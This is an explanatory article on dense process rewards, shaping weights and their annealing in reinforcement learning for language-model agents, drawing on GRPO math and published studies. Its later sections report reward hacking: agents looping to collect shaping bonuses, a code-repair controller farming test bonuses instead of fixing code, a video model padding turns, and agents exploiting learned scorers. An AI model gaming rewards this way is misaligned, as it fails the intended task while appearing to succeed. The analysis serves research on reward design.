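# Annealing dense process rewards in reinforcement learning for agents

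## Reinforcement learning and the problem of rare rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds, and the training algorithm raises the probability of behaviour that earned a high numerical score, called the reward. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robots and energy storage, and since the early 2020s to large language models. Much current research involves training language models as agents, meaning systems that pursue a task over many turns and use software tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

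Such tasks are long, and a reward that arrives only on completion gives the agent very little to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, then reduce the weight of those rewards as training goes on, which is called annealing. Explaining why they add these rewards and then reduce them requires some terminology.

### A task with a dozen tool calls

A user might give a language-model agent access to their notes, contacts and payment apps and ask it to pay back each flatmate for the groceries in a shared note. The agent has to log in to the notes app, find and read the note, log in to the payment app, look up each flatmate and send each transfer. This takes about a dozen tool calls, all of them necessary. At the end, a program checks the account records and passes the attempt only if the right people received the right amounts. Training tasks can run longer.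 In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, where its attempts averaged 42.5 turns.

The *state* at a given moment consists of the request, the calls and replies so far, and the contents of the apps. The agent observes only part of the state, which includes, for example, notes it has not opened. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats the model's complete response at one turn as the *action*. A single action therefore contains many tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time.

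The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, from the request to the final check. Because the policy is probabilistic, two rollouts on the same request usually differ.

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of what training maximises. It is the expected *discounted return*, where the return from step t is

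Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the twelfth call, the return from the first call is γ¹¹, which is about 0.90 for γ = 0.99 and about 0.31 for γ = 0.9.

The *value* of a state is the average return the policy earns from there. The value of an action is the average return if the agent takes that action and then follows the policy. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of the state. Suppose that, six calls into the flatmates task, the agent succeeds 10% of the time overall, but 25% of the time if its seventh call opens the right contact list. Without discounting, that call has an advantage of +0.15, so training should make it more likely.

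### Rewards for the task and rewards for guidance

The designer uses the *task reward*, R, to define what they want and to judge the trained agent. In the flatmates task, R is an *outcome reward*, which arrives only at the end and is 1 if the final check passes and 0 if it fails. It is also *sparse* because it arrives at a single step. A *process reward* is given for an intermediate step, such as a valid login, and can come from hand-written rules, human labels or another model. Rewards that arrive at many steps are *dense*.

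The meaning of "dense" varies between papers. Pu and colleagues use it for a reward equal to the fraction of a task's tests that the agent's final result passes. Like their sparse reward, which requires every test to pass, this reward arrives only at the end, but it gives partial credit.

A *shaping reward*, F, is an extra reward that the designer adds during training to guide learning. The agent then trains on

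R + wF

where the *shaping weight* w sets how much the guidance counts. Suppose F pays 1/12 for each correct call and w is 0.5. A rollout that gets six calls right and then fails earns 0.25, and a complete success earns 1.5. With w at zero the same two rollouts earn 0 and 1, the task reward alone. Annealing lowers w over the course of training, usually towards zero.

### Why sparse rewards are hard to learn from

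*Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on language-model agents with long tasks, treats exploration and credit assignment as separate difficulties that arise when every step but the last gives zero reward.

Exploration is the search for behaviour that earns any reward. An agent that makes the right call 90% of the time makes twelve correct calls in a row in 28% of rollouts. At 80% per call, it succeeds in 7% of rollouts, and at 70%, in 1.4%, or about one in 72. This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that any single error fails the task. Real agents can often recover from an error, for example by retrying a failed login, but long tasks are still much harder to complete by luck than short ones. Until the first success, an agent receives the same reward for getting eleven calls right as it would for incoherent output.

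Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions produced an outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". They illustrate it with a small decision problem in which the agent makes a series of choices, but only the first determines whether it reaches the goal. The final reward contains no direct evidence that the later choices were irrelevant.

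Longer rollouts make this problem worse. Zhang says agents' rollouts run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes a wrong call at turn 3 and dozens of sensible ones afterwards, a single penalty at the end applies equally to all of them. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn problem. The estimate comes from a scaling argument, not a measurement, so the exact factor deserves little weight, though the direction seems right. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats the gap between one terminal reward and the few pivotal decisions behind it as a fundamental bottleneck.

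### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Both difficulties take a precise form in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that many developers use to train language-model agents. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate values, and those estimates are hard to get right when only the last token carries a reward. GRPO drops the second model. For each task it samples a group of n rollouts and uses their average reward as the baseline. Rollout i receives the advantage

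Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where rᵢ is now the total reward of rollout i and std is the standard deviation within the group. With an outcome reward, every token in the rollout gets this same number. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. (GRPO also limits the size of each change, and the original version penalises drift away from a reference model.)

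If four of eight rollouts of the flatmates task succeed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, it gets about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Pu and colleagues show that, in general, a lone success in a group of n gets √(n − 1) and so weighs n − 1 times as much as any single failure.

If all eight fail, every reward is 0, so the mean, the numerators and the standard deviation are also 0, and the fraction is undefined. To avoid this, *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a small constant in the denominator, while *Where Groups Split* (2026) sets the advantage to zero by convention. Either way, the rewards produce no update, and the same is true when all eight succeed.

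Penalizing wrong answers more harshly does not help, because GRPO compares rollouts only with one another. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system for reasoning models, gives a wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of 0, but a group of uniformly wrong answers still has zero advantage. Pu and colleagues call this effect signal starvation, and He and colleagues call it advantage collapse. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses "zero-variance prompts" for the tasks that trigger it.

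A shaping reward can break the tie, but only if F varies within the group. Eight failed rollouts that got different numbers of calls right have different values of R + wF, so the group yields an update. There is still no update if all eight stall at the same login and get the same bonus.

### The chance that a group carries a signal

Let p be the probability that one rollout succeeds, and treat the n rollouts in a group as independent. All of them succeed with probability pⁿ and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. These events exclude each other, so the probability of a mixed group, with at least one success and at least one failure, is

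1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Pu and colleagues call this quantity signal coverage. It depends heavily on p:

| Success rate p | n = 8 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 28% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% | 96% |
| 0.20 | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.50 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 81% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 28% | 47% |

The flatmates agent that makes the right decision 70% of the time has a probability of success, p, of about 0.014. With eight rollouts per group, roughly nine groups in ten give it no learning signal.

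More rollouts provide more signal, and Pu and colleagues base their outcome-only training protocol, CANOPY, on this. When the success rate p is small, the group size needed for a coverage of τ is about ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p). A coverage of 80% takes 32 rollouts at p = 0.05, about 160 at p = 0.01 and about 1,600 at p = 0.001. The required group size grows in proportion to 1/p, and if the agent never succeeds, no group size is large enough.

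The little signal available at low p is also erratic. With p = 0.01 and n = 8, about 97% of mixed groups contain exactly one success. The whole update then depends on one lucky rollout, and every token in it gets the same large advantage whether or not it helped, so credit assignment is hardest when successes are rarest.

*PATS* (2026), a paper on training agents with hints, differentiates the formula and finds that coverage has a single maximum at p = 1/2. It presents this as an observation about an idealised model and does not suggest that designers should hold every task at 50% success. For groups of eight, any p between 0.2 and 0.8 gives at least 83% coverage. Monitoring training by average success can be misleading, because coverage is concave in p, so a mix of easy and hard tasks has less coverage than its average success rate implies. If half the tasks always succeed and half never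 do, average success is 50% but coverage is zero.

Uniform groups are common. He and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured collapse rates of 28–45%. Across 245 training configurations, the collapse rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its rollouts fail. Neither figure establishes causation, since a stronger model both scores higher and has fewer groups in which every rollout fails.

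The signal also vanishes when nearly every rollout succeeds. *DAPO* reports that the share of all-correct groups rises steadily during training. It discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This stops uniform groups from diluting the batch, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that it also discards the hard tasks, where the agent has most to learn. In Pu and colleagues' AppWorld run, with 32 rollouts per task, all-failed groups disappeared within about ten steps, and all-successful groups came to dominate as the training reward passed 0.99.

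An all-successful group uses computation, but the agent has little left to learn from that task. An all-failed group is a more serious problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats it as the central case, because the policy has not yet produced a successful attempt to learn from. To get an update from such groups, He and colleagues include invented positive rewards when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. This is one part of a method that raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points in their experiments. By their formula, though, every real rollout in an all-failed group receives the same negative advantage, so the update pushes the agent away from everything it tried without indicating which failure came closest to success.

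A shaping reward F can rank failed attempts, which is most useful early in training, when nearly every attempt fails. But while its weight w is above zero, the agent trains on something other than the task reward R, and it may learn to collect F at the expense of R. The design problem is to guide the agent early without changing what it finally learns to do.

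## Dense process rewards and how they speed early learning

To give a process reward, a designer needs a way to judge a step before the outcome of the attempt is known. Developers of language-model agents have found several methods, which differ in cost, accuracy and the tasks they suit.

### Where process rewards come from

A hand-written rule takes fewer resources than any other judge of an agent's steps. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a customer service voice agent, which talks to a simulated caller and uses tools to read and change a database. The agent earns 0.1 for each tool call that executes and loses 0.1 for each that fails. If it mishears a digit of an order number, the lookup fails and it loses 0.1 at that turn. With an outcome reward alone, the same mistake would show up only as a zero at the end of an attempt of up to 50 steps. The database checks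 each call with no extra work, but the rule confirms only that the call ran, not that it helped the caller.

Designers can also apply rules to a recording of the attempt after it ends, as *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) does. A step that fails a check scores zero. A step to which no check applies is left out of the normalisation, so the agent does not lose reward just because nobody wrote a check for what it did.

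Some tasks have a solver, a conventional program that works out good moves and can be used to score each step. Yuan, Xu and colleagues did this for three puzzles in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026). In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse, the solver searches for the shortest solutions from the current position. A move that begins one of them earns +1, any other legal move 0, and an illegal move −1. In Minesweeper, the solver has only the information the agent has, so it calculates the probability of a mine under each square and rewards the safest choice. Even this solver wins only 79% of games, so a move that earns +1 is the safest available but does not guarantee a win. After training, the agent plays without the solver.

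Few practical tasks have a solver. For a customer-service benchmark, Yuan and colleagues used an expert language model's choices instead. This approach still beat outcome-only training on held-out tasks, but the expert model can be wrong.

When no rule or solver is available to score steps, a second model can learn to score them from experience. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) tests one such method, AgentPRM, on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent first plays 10,000 rollouts, repeating tasks so that some states recur. The training target for each action in a state is the average discounted return of the rollouts that took that action there. If ten rollouts open the fridge in the same state and four go on to succeed, the target is 0.4 before discounting. The second model learns to predict these averages, which estimate each action's value, and the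 agent then trains on the predictions.

The scorer learned from the old policy's behaviour, so its predictions become less reliable as the policy changes. Choudhury therefore repeated the whole cycle, and over three rounds success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. This rise does not show how much faster AgentPRM learns than an agent trained on outcomes alone, because most of the systems in the comparison were larger prompted models.

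Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, infer step scores from comparisons between whole rollouts. Their method, Online Process Reward Learning, pairs a better rollout with a worse one on the same task. It trains a scorer, itself a language model, to favour the actions in the better rollout over those in the worse one. The reward for action a is then

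r(a) = β log [π_scorer(a) / π_old(a)]

where π_old is the agent's policy before the update and β is 0.05. An action to which the scorer gives twice the old policy's probability earns about +0.035, and an action to which it gives half earns about −0.035. Nobody has to label individual steps. But the scorer gets new information only from tasks on which some rollouts did better than others, so the method cannot get started until the agent has had some success.

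Another approach starts from the final reward and divides it among the steps. In *SPA-RL* (2025), Wang, Leong and colleagues train an estimator to assign each step a contribution, so that the contributions in a rollout add up to the final reward. In a successful run of the flatmates task, opening the right contact list might receive 0.2 and a redundant check 0.01, and the contributions of all the steps would add up to about 1.

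### From a tie to a ranking

The effect of per-turn credit on a GRPO update is easiest to see in a group where every rollout fails. Fan and colleagues sample four rollouts per task. With an outcome reward, four failures all score 0, so the group produces no update. In their example, credit for tool calls changes the scores to 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.148, which gives the advantages in the third column below. The last two columns show what would change if the fourth rollout had completed the task and also earned an outcome reward of 1.

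| Rollout | Score if all four fail | Advantage | Score if the fourth succeeds | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +1.18 | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −1.52 | −0.10 | −1.07 |
| 3 | 0.20 | +0.51 | 0.20 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.17 | 1.10 | +1.63 |

When all four rollouts fail, the update favours the one with the best record of tool calls. If another rollout succeeds, that favoured rollout's advantage turns negative. Small process rewards can therefore guide the agent while it fails and be outweighed by the outcome reward once it starts to succeed.

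Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, lowering the shaping weight weakens the guidance only in groups where some rollouts succeed and others fail. In a group where every rollout fails, halving the credit per call from 0.1 to 0.05 halves every score, but it also halves the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The guidance in these groups keeps almost its full strength until the weight is at or very near zero.

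The example simplifies the method slightly. Fan and colleagues calculate a separate score for each turn, equal to the discounted sum of the rewards from that turn onwards. A failed call therefore lowers the scores of its own turn and earlier turns, but not later ones.

In the training runs, 99.6% of groups had a training signal with per-turn credit, compared with 16% with the outcome reward alone. If every task were equally hard, a signal in 16% of groups of four would correspond to a success rate of about 4%. However, the 99.6% figure includes groups with any difference in score, whether or not the higher-scoring rollout came closer to helping the caller.

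Training raised the agent's success rate from 24% to 53% on τ-Voice, a separate benchmark with different simulated callers and telephone-quality audio. But Fan and colleagues give no success rate for an agent trained on outcomes alone, and they note that such an agent still learns. Their study shows that dense rewards make use of groups that would otherwise be wasted, but it does not establish how much of the final improvement comes from this.

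### Why nearer rewards speed learning

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the benefit of shaping through the *reward horizon*, which is roughly how far ahead the agent must look before the rewards distinguish a good action from a bad one. With an outcome reward, the horizon can be the whole task. A good shaping reward shortens it, so the agent can learn each decision from what happens soon afterwards. For a simple algorithm, they prove that learning time depends on the size of the region the agent must explore within this horizon, not on the size of the whole problem.

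Suppose an agent doesn't know how to do the flatmates task and picks at random among five plausible calls at each of twelve steps. With an outcome reward, its first success takes 5¹² attempts on average, or about 244 million. Now suppose the agent gets intermediate rewards and retains each rewarded stretch of calls. If a reward arrives after every fourth correct call, each stretch takes an average of 5⁴ = 625 attempts, and all three take 1,875. If a reward arrives after every correct call, the total is 60. The average number of attempts grows exponentially with the distance between rewards, but only in proportion to the number of stretches.

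A pretrained language model starts far above random choice, and dense rewards help it less as it improves. At 70% accuracy per call, the outcome reward provides no signal in most groups of eight rollouts, but 94% of groups contain both right and wrong first calls, so a reward for the first call provides a signal in those groups. At 95% accuracy per call, 54% of rollouts succeed, and the outcome reward alone provides a signal in 99% of groups. Dense rewards therefore help exploration most early in training, which is the basic reason to reduce their weight later, though they can still help with credit assignment then.

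Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analyse sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs to find a good policy. They assume the designer can estimate the best achievable value of each state to within a known factor. Their algorithm uses these estimates to direct exploration, and it can neglect states that would not be worth visiting even at the highest value the estimates allow. This saves a lot of experience when the estimates rule out much of the environment. The estimates act partly through an exploration bonus that shrinks as the agent revisits a state, so their guidance weakens with experience.

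Both analyses depend on the guidance being informative. A reward given at every step does not usefully shorten the horizon if it is unrelated to progress.

### Faster, higher or steadier

Dense rewards could help an agent reach a given score in fewer updates, finish at a higher score, or train more stably, with fewer swings and collapses. These benefits are easy to confuse, because an agent that learns slowly also finishes at a lower score if training stops early.

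Two studies help to separate them. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, compared rewards for language models that search for information or play Sokoban. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a different type of agent to align crystals in an X-ray beam. The table compares their final results with those of two methods described above.

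| Comparison | Outcome reward only | With process rewards | Benefit shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, search | 43.2% correct | 44.7% correct | Faster, steadier, slightly higher |
| Wei and colleagues, Sokoban | 38.3% solved | 65.6% solved | Higher after 300 steps |
| Liu and colleagues, online shopping | 77.4% success | 86.5% success | Faster, higher |
| Yuan and colleagues, Sokoban | 12.2% solved | 28.4% solved | Higher, with unequal computation |
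| Oppliger and colleagues, crystals | Same final level | Same final level | Faster |

Wei and colleagues used three reward structures. The first rewards only the outcome. The second, a merged version, adds the intermediate rewards to the outcome reward and gives the sum at the end. The third, a per-turn version, gives each intermediate reward at the turn that earned it. The merged and per-turn versions give a rollout the same total by definition, so any difference between them comes from timing, which affects credit assignment.

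The Sokoban agent earned 10 for solving the puzzle, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 0.5 for correctly formatted reasoning, and lost 0.1 for each step that left the puzzle unsolved. Under PPO, it solved 38.3% of puzzles with the outcome reward, 50.8% with merged rewards and 65.6% with per-turn rewards. Adding the extra rewards therefore raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and giving them at each turn raised it by another 14.8. All the agents trained for 300 steps, so the outcome-only agent might have caught up with more training.

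The contrast was sharper in a two-turn search task, in which the agent queried Wikipedia once and then answered. The model scored 4.7% before training, but after GRPO with an outcome reward it made no successful tool calls and gave no correct answers. It scored 33.5% with merged rewards and 50.1% with per-turn rewards. The per-turn version of GRPO needs no more computation than ordinary GRPO for two turns, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of turns because it samples a fresh group of continuations at each one.

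Wei and colleagues used PPO to train agents on searches of up to four turns. Another language model, which was given the correct answer, scored each turn. It gave 0.3 for retrieving relevant information and 0.1 for correct formatting, and deducted 0.1 for every search so far. Across five runs, agents with per-turn rewards learned faster during the first 100 steps and then kept improving, while agents with outcome or merged rewards varied widely and sometimes got worse.

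The final gap in this experiment was only 1.5 percentage points and is hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues reported the last stable version of any baseline that collapsed, which leaves out much of the harm from instability. The outcome-only score came from a publicly released model, and the merged score came from another paper that used a different set of intermediate rewards. Formatting may also explain part of the gain, since 99.9% of the per-turn agent's output had the correct format, compared with 89.5% for the outcome-only agent.

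Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that step rewards both speed up learning and raise final performance. They added their step rewards to RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent took 105 training steps to match the score of an agent trained only on outcome rewards, which was about twice as fast. Its final success rate was also higher, at 86.5% against 77.4%, averaged over three runs. In a visual version of Sokoban, the success rates were 91.7% with step rewards and 86.3% without.

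In single-run tests on WebShop, adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before calculating advantages gave 81.3% success, while calculating separate advantages for steps and rollouts gave 89.1%. Scoring every token instead of every step lowered success to 82.0%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise in such detailed scores.

The crystal experiment shows that faster learning does not always produce a better agent. The agent turns a crystal until one of its symmetry axes lines up with the beam. The dense reward depends on how much each turn reduces the remaining angle. The sparse reward deducts 1 for every step, whichever way the crystal turns, and both rewards add 100 for success. In five simulated training runs with each reward, Oppliger and colleagues found that the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same performance by the end.

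The likely reason is that the agent could find the target without guidance. It had up to 50 moves to come within five degrees of the target, and the cubic crystal in this test has several equivalent targets. The learning algorithm also stores past attempts and trains on them repeatedly, so it can learn more from a rare success than GRPO, which normally uses a group of rollouts for one round of updates and then discards it. A dense reward is more likely to improve final performance when an agent trained only on outcome rewards would get stuck, as it did in the two-turn search task.

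Yuan and colleagues report some of the largest gaps, including 80.6% against 29.0% on Sudoku and 32.6% against 4.2% on Minesweeper. But the solver also influenced which moves were played during training. At each position the agent proposed four moves, and the environment carried out one of those the solver rated highest. The agent therefore practised from better positions than an outcome-only agent would reach. The total computation also differed, so the results support the method as a whole but do not isolate the effect of the dense reward.

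Training stability depends on how accurate the step scores are. In one of Choudhury's experiments, a scorer trained on 10,000 rollouts was so noisy that the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then gave half the weight to a second estimate, which measured how much each action improved on the usual behaviour of an existing agent with 65% success. Training became much steadier and success reached 82%. The second estimate drew on 70,000 rollouts from the existing agent, so the steadier run also used far more data.

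Dense rewards can also make an agent perform worse than an outcome reward would. Wei and colleagues split each search rollout into separate one-turn training examples, each with its own reward. The agent trained this way answered 29.3% of questions correctly, compared with 43.2% for outcome-only training. Agents trained on split rollouts often earned high intermediate rewards but still gave wrong answers.

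## How a dense reward can change what the agent learns to do

In a well-known early case, a dense reward misdirected an agent riding a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted the agent to balance and then ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. Balancing needed no dense reward. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article, describes an agent that observed the bicycle's tilt and handlebar angle, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. After about 500 falls on average, it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

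To teach the agent to reach the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal but at first did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it received a reward while approaching the goal and no penalty while moving away. Riding in circles of a certain size is also very stable on a bicycle, so the agent could keep collecting rewards with little risk of falling.

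### When looping beats finishing

A small example shows when such a loop earns more reward than completing the task. An agent stands at a checkpoint, two steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The designer has also added a shaping reward of 0.3 for arriving at the checkpoint, multiplied by the shaping weight w. The agent can step away and back any number of times, and it earns 0.3w on each return. The discount factor is 0.9.

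If the agent walks to the goal, it earns nothing on the first step and 1 on the second, for a return of 0.9. If it loops forever, it earns 0.3w on every second step, for a return of

0.3w × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) = 0.3w × 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.42w

Looping is therefore better when 1.42w exceeds 0.9, or when the weight w is above about 0.63. The agent cannot do better by looping a few times and then finishing, because it faces the same choice each time it returns to the checkpoint.

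| Shaping weight w | Return from looping | Return from the goal | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.42 | 0.90 | Loop forever |
| 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.90 | Loop forever |
| 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.90 | Walk to the goal |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.90 | Walk to the goal |

The shaping reward changes the best policy only when its weight w is above a threshold, here 0.63. Just above the threshold, the best policy never reaches the goal, so the agent loses the entire task reward in exchange for about 1% more training reward. If a designer anneals w from 1 to zero, the best policy stays the same until w falls to 0.63, then switches to the one that is best without shaping.

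The exact threshold, (1 − γ²)/0.3, depends heavily on the discount factor γ. It is about 0.07 when γ = 0.99 and zero without discounting, in which case any positive weight makes endless looping worthwhile unless attempts have a step limit. With a limit, the best plan at any moderate weight is to loop until two steps remain and then walk to the goal, which completes the task but wastes most of the attempt. Ordinary GRPO adds up a rollout's rewards without discounting, so it does not discourage this delay.

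*Progress-SQL* (2026) reports a related failure in a language model trained to turn questions into database queries. During training, the model can correct a query over several turns, and a correct query normally earns less the later it comes. Without this decay, the accumulated reward kept rising, but the number of turns fell at first and then climbed back to a high level. Performance dropped sharply on the final test, which allows only one attempt.

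The threshold is also lower for an unskilled agent. If only 20% of the agent's walks reach the goal and the others end the attempt with nothing, walking is worth 0.18, and looping is better above a weight of about 0.13. So an agent is easiest to distract early in training, when a typical annealing schedule sets the weight highest.

Besides creating a loop, a dense reward can distort the goal if it rewards a step that success does not require, comes from a learned scorer that makes mistakes, or is so large that the task reward hardly matters.

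### Bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly

In a 2026 student project for a Stanford University course, a code-repair agent developed a fault similar to the bicycle's. The students trained a small neural network (about 7,000 parameters) to choose among eight actions, such as editing a program, writing a new test, running the tests and submitting the result. A separate language model, which did not change during training, wrote the code. The task reward was 1 for submitting a program that passed its tests within 20 steps. The shaping reward added 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for each new valid test and 0.10 for a new test that caught the bug, along with several smaller bonuses and penalties.

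The controller repaired about 74% of 29 programs that the students had held out of training when it learned from the task reward alone, but none in any of five runs with the shaping reward. With the shaping reward, it ran the tests on 31% of its steps instead of 8–9%, submitted on 4% instead of 15%, and averaged 14.5 steps per attempt instead of 6.4. After about nine updates, four of the five controllers trained with the shaping reward repaired 80–90% of a smaller sample, but all of them had fallen to zero by the twenty-ninth update.

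The students had already closed one loophole by rewarding only the first test run after each edit, but a controller could still collect more bonuses by making another edit or writing another test. Seven new tests that each catch the bug earn up to 1.05, slightly more than a successful repair. Even so, the best policy under this reward would collect bonuses for most of the 20 steps and then submit a working program. The complete failure must therefore be partly due to how poorly such a small network learned in 4,000 steps. The project tested only one set of bonuses.

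Capping the total bonus may not stop an agent from exploiting it. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about long videos by requesting frames over several turns. In one experiment, the model received a reward of 0.2 for each turn, up to a total of 0.6. Attempts grew to an average of just over three turns, which at first looked like more thorough reasoning. Then training collapsed, and the model produced just enough valid syntax to reach the next turn and answered at random. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a model that delegates work to subagents, call a similar behavior "spurious parallelism", in which the model starts subagents with no useful work to do.

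### Steps that success does not need

A bonus that the agent can collect only once may still mislead it. Suppose the designer of the flatmates task gives a bonus for opening the contact list, but on some requests the shared note already contains everyone's payment details. An agent that skips the contact list on those requests finishes sooner but receives less reward.

Scores for individual steps can also fall while success rises on a larger scale. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents only on the reward for the whole attempt and tracked a score for the quality of each step. On a multi-turn coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097. Either training made individual steps worse in ways that later turns could repair, or the score missed something that mattered for success. In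 both cases, adding the step score to the reward would have discouraged some of the changes that accompanied better results.

In *RLVP*, a study of rewards and penalties for agents' individual actions, Li and Shi (2026) found that this kind of proxy can limit final performance. This happens because an agent rewarded for good procedure, such as reading a file before writing to it, keeps optimising the procedure after it has mastered the task. Li and Shi saw no such limit when they trained a model to prove theorems and rewarded each reduction in the number of goals left to prove. A proof is complete exactly when that number reaches zero, so the agent could not keep improving on the proxy after finishing the task.

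Designers often choose bonuses by intuition, and measurements can show that the intuition was wrong. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents to handle requests from airline customers. Their first dense reward gave 1 for a tool call that exactly matched the reference solution, 0.3 for any look-up and 0.1 for other changes to the database. In 5,952 rollouts, look-ups were equally common in successful and failed attempts, while the other database changes were more common in failed ones.

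The larger of their two models succeeded in 58% of test conversations before training, 54% after training with the dense reward, and 68% after training with the outcome reward. Li and Shi cite this work as a warning that naive per-turn rewards can lower performance.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the 14-point gap suggests. According to the abstract, the gap came from bonuses that ended up pushing the agent in the wrong direction. In the paper's own breakdown, however, these bonuses account for only 5% of the gap, updates spread over uninformative turns for another 25%, and the dense-reward run's lower learning rate for 70%. The first two causes, which concern the reward, therefore account for about 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a test of 200 conversations. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO on the outcome reward alone also scored 54%.

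Modecrua and colleagues then removed the bonus for look-ups and turned the bonus for unmatched database changes into a penalty. They also changed how they calculated advantages. The resulting agent scored 69.5%, well above the first dense-reward agent but only 1.5 points above the best outcome-only agent. Their check of each bonus against actual outcomes seems sensible, but the experiment does not show how much harm the original bonuses did.

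### Scorers that err where the agent now goes

A learned scorer makes more errors as the policy changes. Random errors would mostly slow learning down, but training raises the probability of whatever scores well, including useless steps that the scorer overrates. Suppose a scorer overrates one kind of useless step, which makes up 1% of the agent's steps at the start. The scorer looks 99% accurate on a sample of the agent's early behaviour. If that step gets a higher reward than useful ones, the agent takes it more and more often, and the scorer's accuracy falls even though the scorer hasn't changed.

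DeepSeek gave this problem as one reason for not using such scorers, called process reward models, to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Li and Shi note that the company described them as "inevitably" hackable. Retraining the scorer to keep up with the policy would have taken more computation and complicated training. DeepSeek also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It was hard to tell whether a step was correct, too, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too slow to produce in large numbers.

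Defining steps is less of a problem for agents that use tools, because each turn is a natural step and the environment can check some turns. "Inevitably" also seems too strong for agents in general. Choudhury, and separately Liu and colleagues, improved agents with learned scorers that they updated as the policy changed. But their training runs were far smaller than DeepSeek's, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to find a scorer's mistakes. Li and Shi avoid learned judges and reward or penalise only actions that a program can check, on the grounds that an agent which cannot exploit a rule may learn to exploit the judge instead.

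### Bonuses that drown the task reward

A bonus for a useful step can distort the goal if it is too large, even if it is given only once and the check for the step is accurate. Suppose a customer-service agent earns 1 for success and 0.3w for each different record it consults, where w is the weight on the bonus. A failed attempt that consults eight records earns 2.4w, while a successful attempt that consults three earns 1 + 0.9w. When w is above two-thirds, the failed attempt scores higher, and GRPO gives it the larger advantage.

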